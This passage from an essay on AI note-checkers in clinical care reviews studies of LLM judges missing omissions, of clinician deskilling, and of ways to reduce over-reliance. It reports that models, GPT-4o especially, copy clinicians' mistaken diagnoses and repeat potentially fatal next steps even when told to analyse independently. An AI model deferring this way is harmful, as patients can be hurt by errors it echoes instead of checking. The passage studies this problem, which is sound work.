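How much a green tick should reassure clinicians depends on how well the model detects omissions, and LLMs seem to be much worse at detecting omissions than false statements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of LLM judge on pairs of clinical notes that differed in a single planted error. The LLM read each note with the transcript of the consultation and scored it. When the error was something added or altered, the designs scored the flawed note lower than the correct one in 79% to 94% of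 pairs. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Given a single note, none of the designs could reliably tell whether it had an omission.

Rewording the request or taking a vote among several answers did not solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete notes. At those rates, if 30% of notes lack an important fact, a note that passes the check still has a 22% chance of lacking one.

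AI Consult has a different task. It has no transcript, so it must compare the note with what a note about such a patient should contain, and Penda's guideline summaries and sample answers give it specific items to look for. The figures from Fox and colleagues therefore don't apply to it, but their explanation probably does. They suggest that a model has nothing to check when asked "Is anything missing?" but does when asked "Does the note record bladder function?"

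Narrow instructions may also lead a model to leave out danger signs. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a specific task, omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. AI Consult gives GPT-4o a separate task at each of five stages, so the model could in principle omit a danger sign because it belongs to another stage.

### When the clinician and the checker make the same mistake

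A second opinion is most useful from someone who has examined the patient independently. A note checker has only the clinician's account, so it lacks any information she didn't ask for, and her written impression may bias its output.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* measured how much clinicians' views sway models. The researchers gave 21 versions of eight models 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first alone and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. They told the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone, partly by copying it. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average.

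The losses varied widely around this average. GPT-4o, which AI Consult used in both Kenyan studies, lost 29.8 points, the most of any model, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting lost none. The misleading lists also contained next steps that clinicians had judged harmful. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could have been fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at the same setting.

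Newer models should therefore be better at challenging a clinician's impression, although this study had them make diagnoses rather than critique notes. They cannot recover a symptom that nobody recorded. At best, they will flag the missing question so the clinician can ask it.

Shared mistakes matter even if the tool's overall accuracy stays the same. In the worked example, the clinician missed 30% of seriously ill patients and the tool missed 40%, but only 12% were missed by both because their misses were independent. If the tool instead missed 70% of the patients she missed and about 27% of the rest, it would still miss 40% overall and score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, but 21% would be missed by both. A more informative test would measure how many of the clinicians' missed cases the tool can find.

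For the man with back pain, the GP might write a short note that fits a strain, and the checker might find no inconsistencies and show a green tick. She could easily take the tick as independent support for her diagnosis, although it mostly reflects what she wrote.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

Deskilling is a clinician's loss of unaided ability after working with a tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of examinations that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

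This was an observational comparison of two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors were also still using AI for other patients, and may have become less vigilant on the days without it rather than less able to see polyps.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

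| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, their adjusted odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.73. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a lasting loss of that size, though the two studies measured different things.

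Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. This is plausible, but their study could have missed a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. These doctors' examinations spanned about two years, during which they would normally have improved, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not fall and doctors who were already good at finding polyps improved faster, but there too they may have improved with practice alone.

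A polyp detector also differs greatly from a prompt that asks a question. The detector searches for polyps itself, and Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when they used one. With a prompt about bladder function, the GP still has to question the patient and interpret his answer. She might stop remembering the question because the software always supplies it, or she might learn it through repetition. The fall in first-pass red alerts at Penda suggests some learning, but clinicians may have learned only what to write.

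### How to tell learning from dependence

The best test would be to take the prompts away. Before a rollout, researchers would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without them. After six months, they would switch the prompts off for half of the clinicians who had them. Actors posing as patients, some with back pain, would then visit all the clinicians and record which questions each one asked.

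| What the actors record | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Former users ask more than clinicians who never had the tool, and still do two months later | Learning |
| Former users ask less at first, then recover | They had left the search to the tool |
| Former users ask less and do not recover | Deskilling |
| Former users write fuller notes but ask the same questions | They had learned to write for the checker |

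Using actors would also allow the missing experiment on withheld warnings to be run without putting real patients at risk. Researchers could suppress a warning during an actor's visit to a clinician who still had the tool, and see whether the clinician asked the question anyway.

Such a trial would need about 385 visits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often clinicians ask a particular question. If each clinician saw five actors and the intraclass correlation were 0.1, it would need about 540 visits, or 108 clinicians, per group. The Kenyan randomised trial had 103 clinicians in total.

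### What reduces over-reliance, and what it costs

One way to reduce over-reliance is to have clinicians record their own view before they see the system's output. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance without lowering accuracy. In the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues, however, people who answered first still abandoned correct answers when the system was wrong. The closest estimate of the extra time required comes from the German students, for whom writing down alternative diagnoses added about half a minute per case.

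Karraz and Shahin argue that this remedy cannot help when a tool misses something, because there is no recommendation to trigger it. That is true if the software prompts clinicians for their view only when it has something to flag. It could instead prompt them at every visit, before showing any result, but at half a minute per visit this would take about eight hours of clinicians' time a day across Penda's 1,000 or more daily visits.

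Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce over-reliance through training had little success. These included exposing people to the machine's failures in advance, teaching them about automation bias and prompting them to verify its output. This is partly because people sometimes look up the right information and still miss the error. The doctors in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of AI training and still scored lower when the advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained group, however, so the training may have helped somewhat.

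Showing clinicians the uncertainty in AI advice looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

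The traffic light shows the doctor which answers to doubt, so it works partly as a second opinion. The trial did not test it separately from the benchmark figure, and the abstract does not report how much time it adds. It would also mislead the doctor if the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. A missing warning is harder to rate because the other models have no recommendation to assess.

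Explanations have helped less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a biased answer did no better after seeing the model's reasoning. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 clinicians a tool that let them explore the data behind its predictions. Senior clinicians used the tool to challenge its predictions and took slightly longer, while juniors explored less and used it to structure their own analysis. Clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

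Some remedies apply to the model and require no extra effort from the clinician. In the study of clinicians' input, telling three newer models that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good ones. The researchers also ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but required many more model calls. Nobody has yet tested either method with clinicians using the output.

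Designers could also replace the green tick with a short list of the items the software checked for and whether each was recorded in the note, such as "Leg strength: recorded. Bladder function: not recorded." The list would take a few seconds to read and would follow the item-by-item checking that Fox and colleagues found worked best. It would also make it harder for clinicians to mistake a check of the note for a check of the patient, but this design too needs testing.
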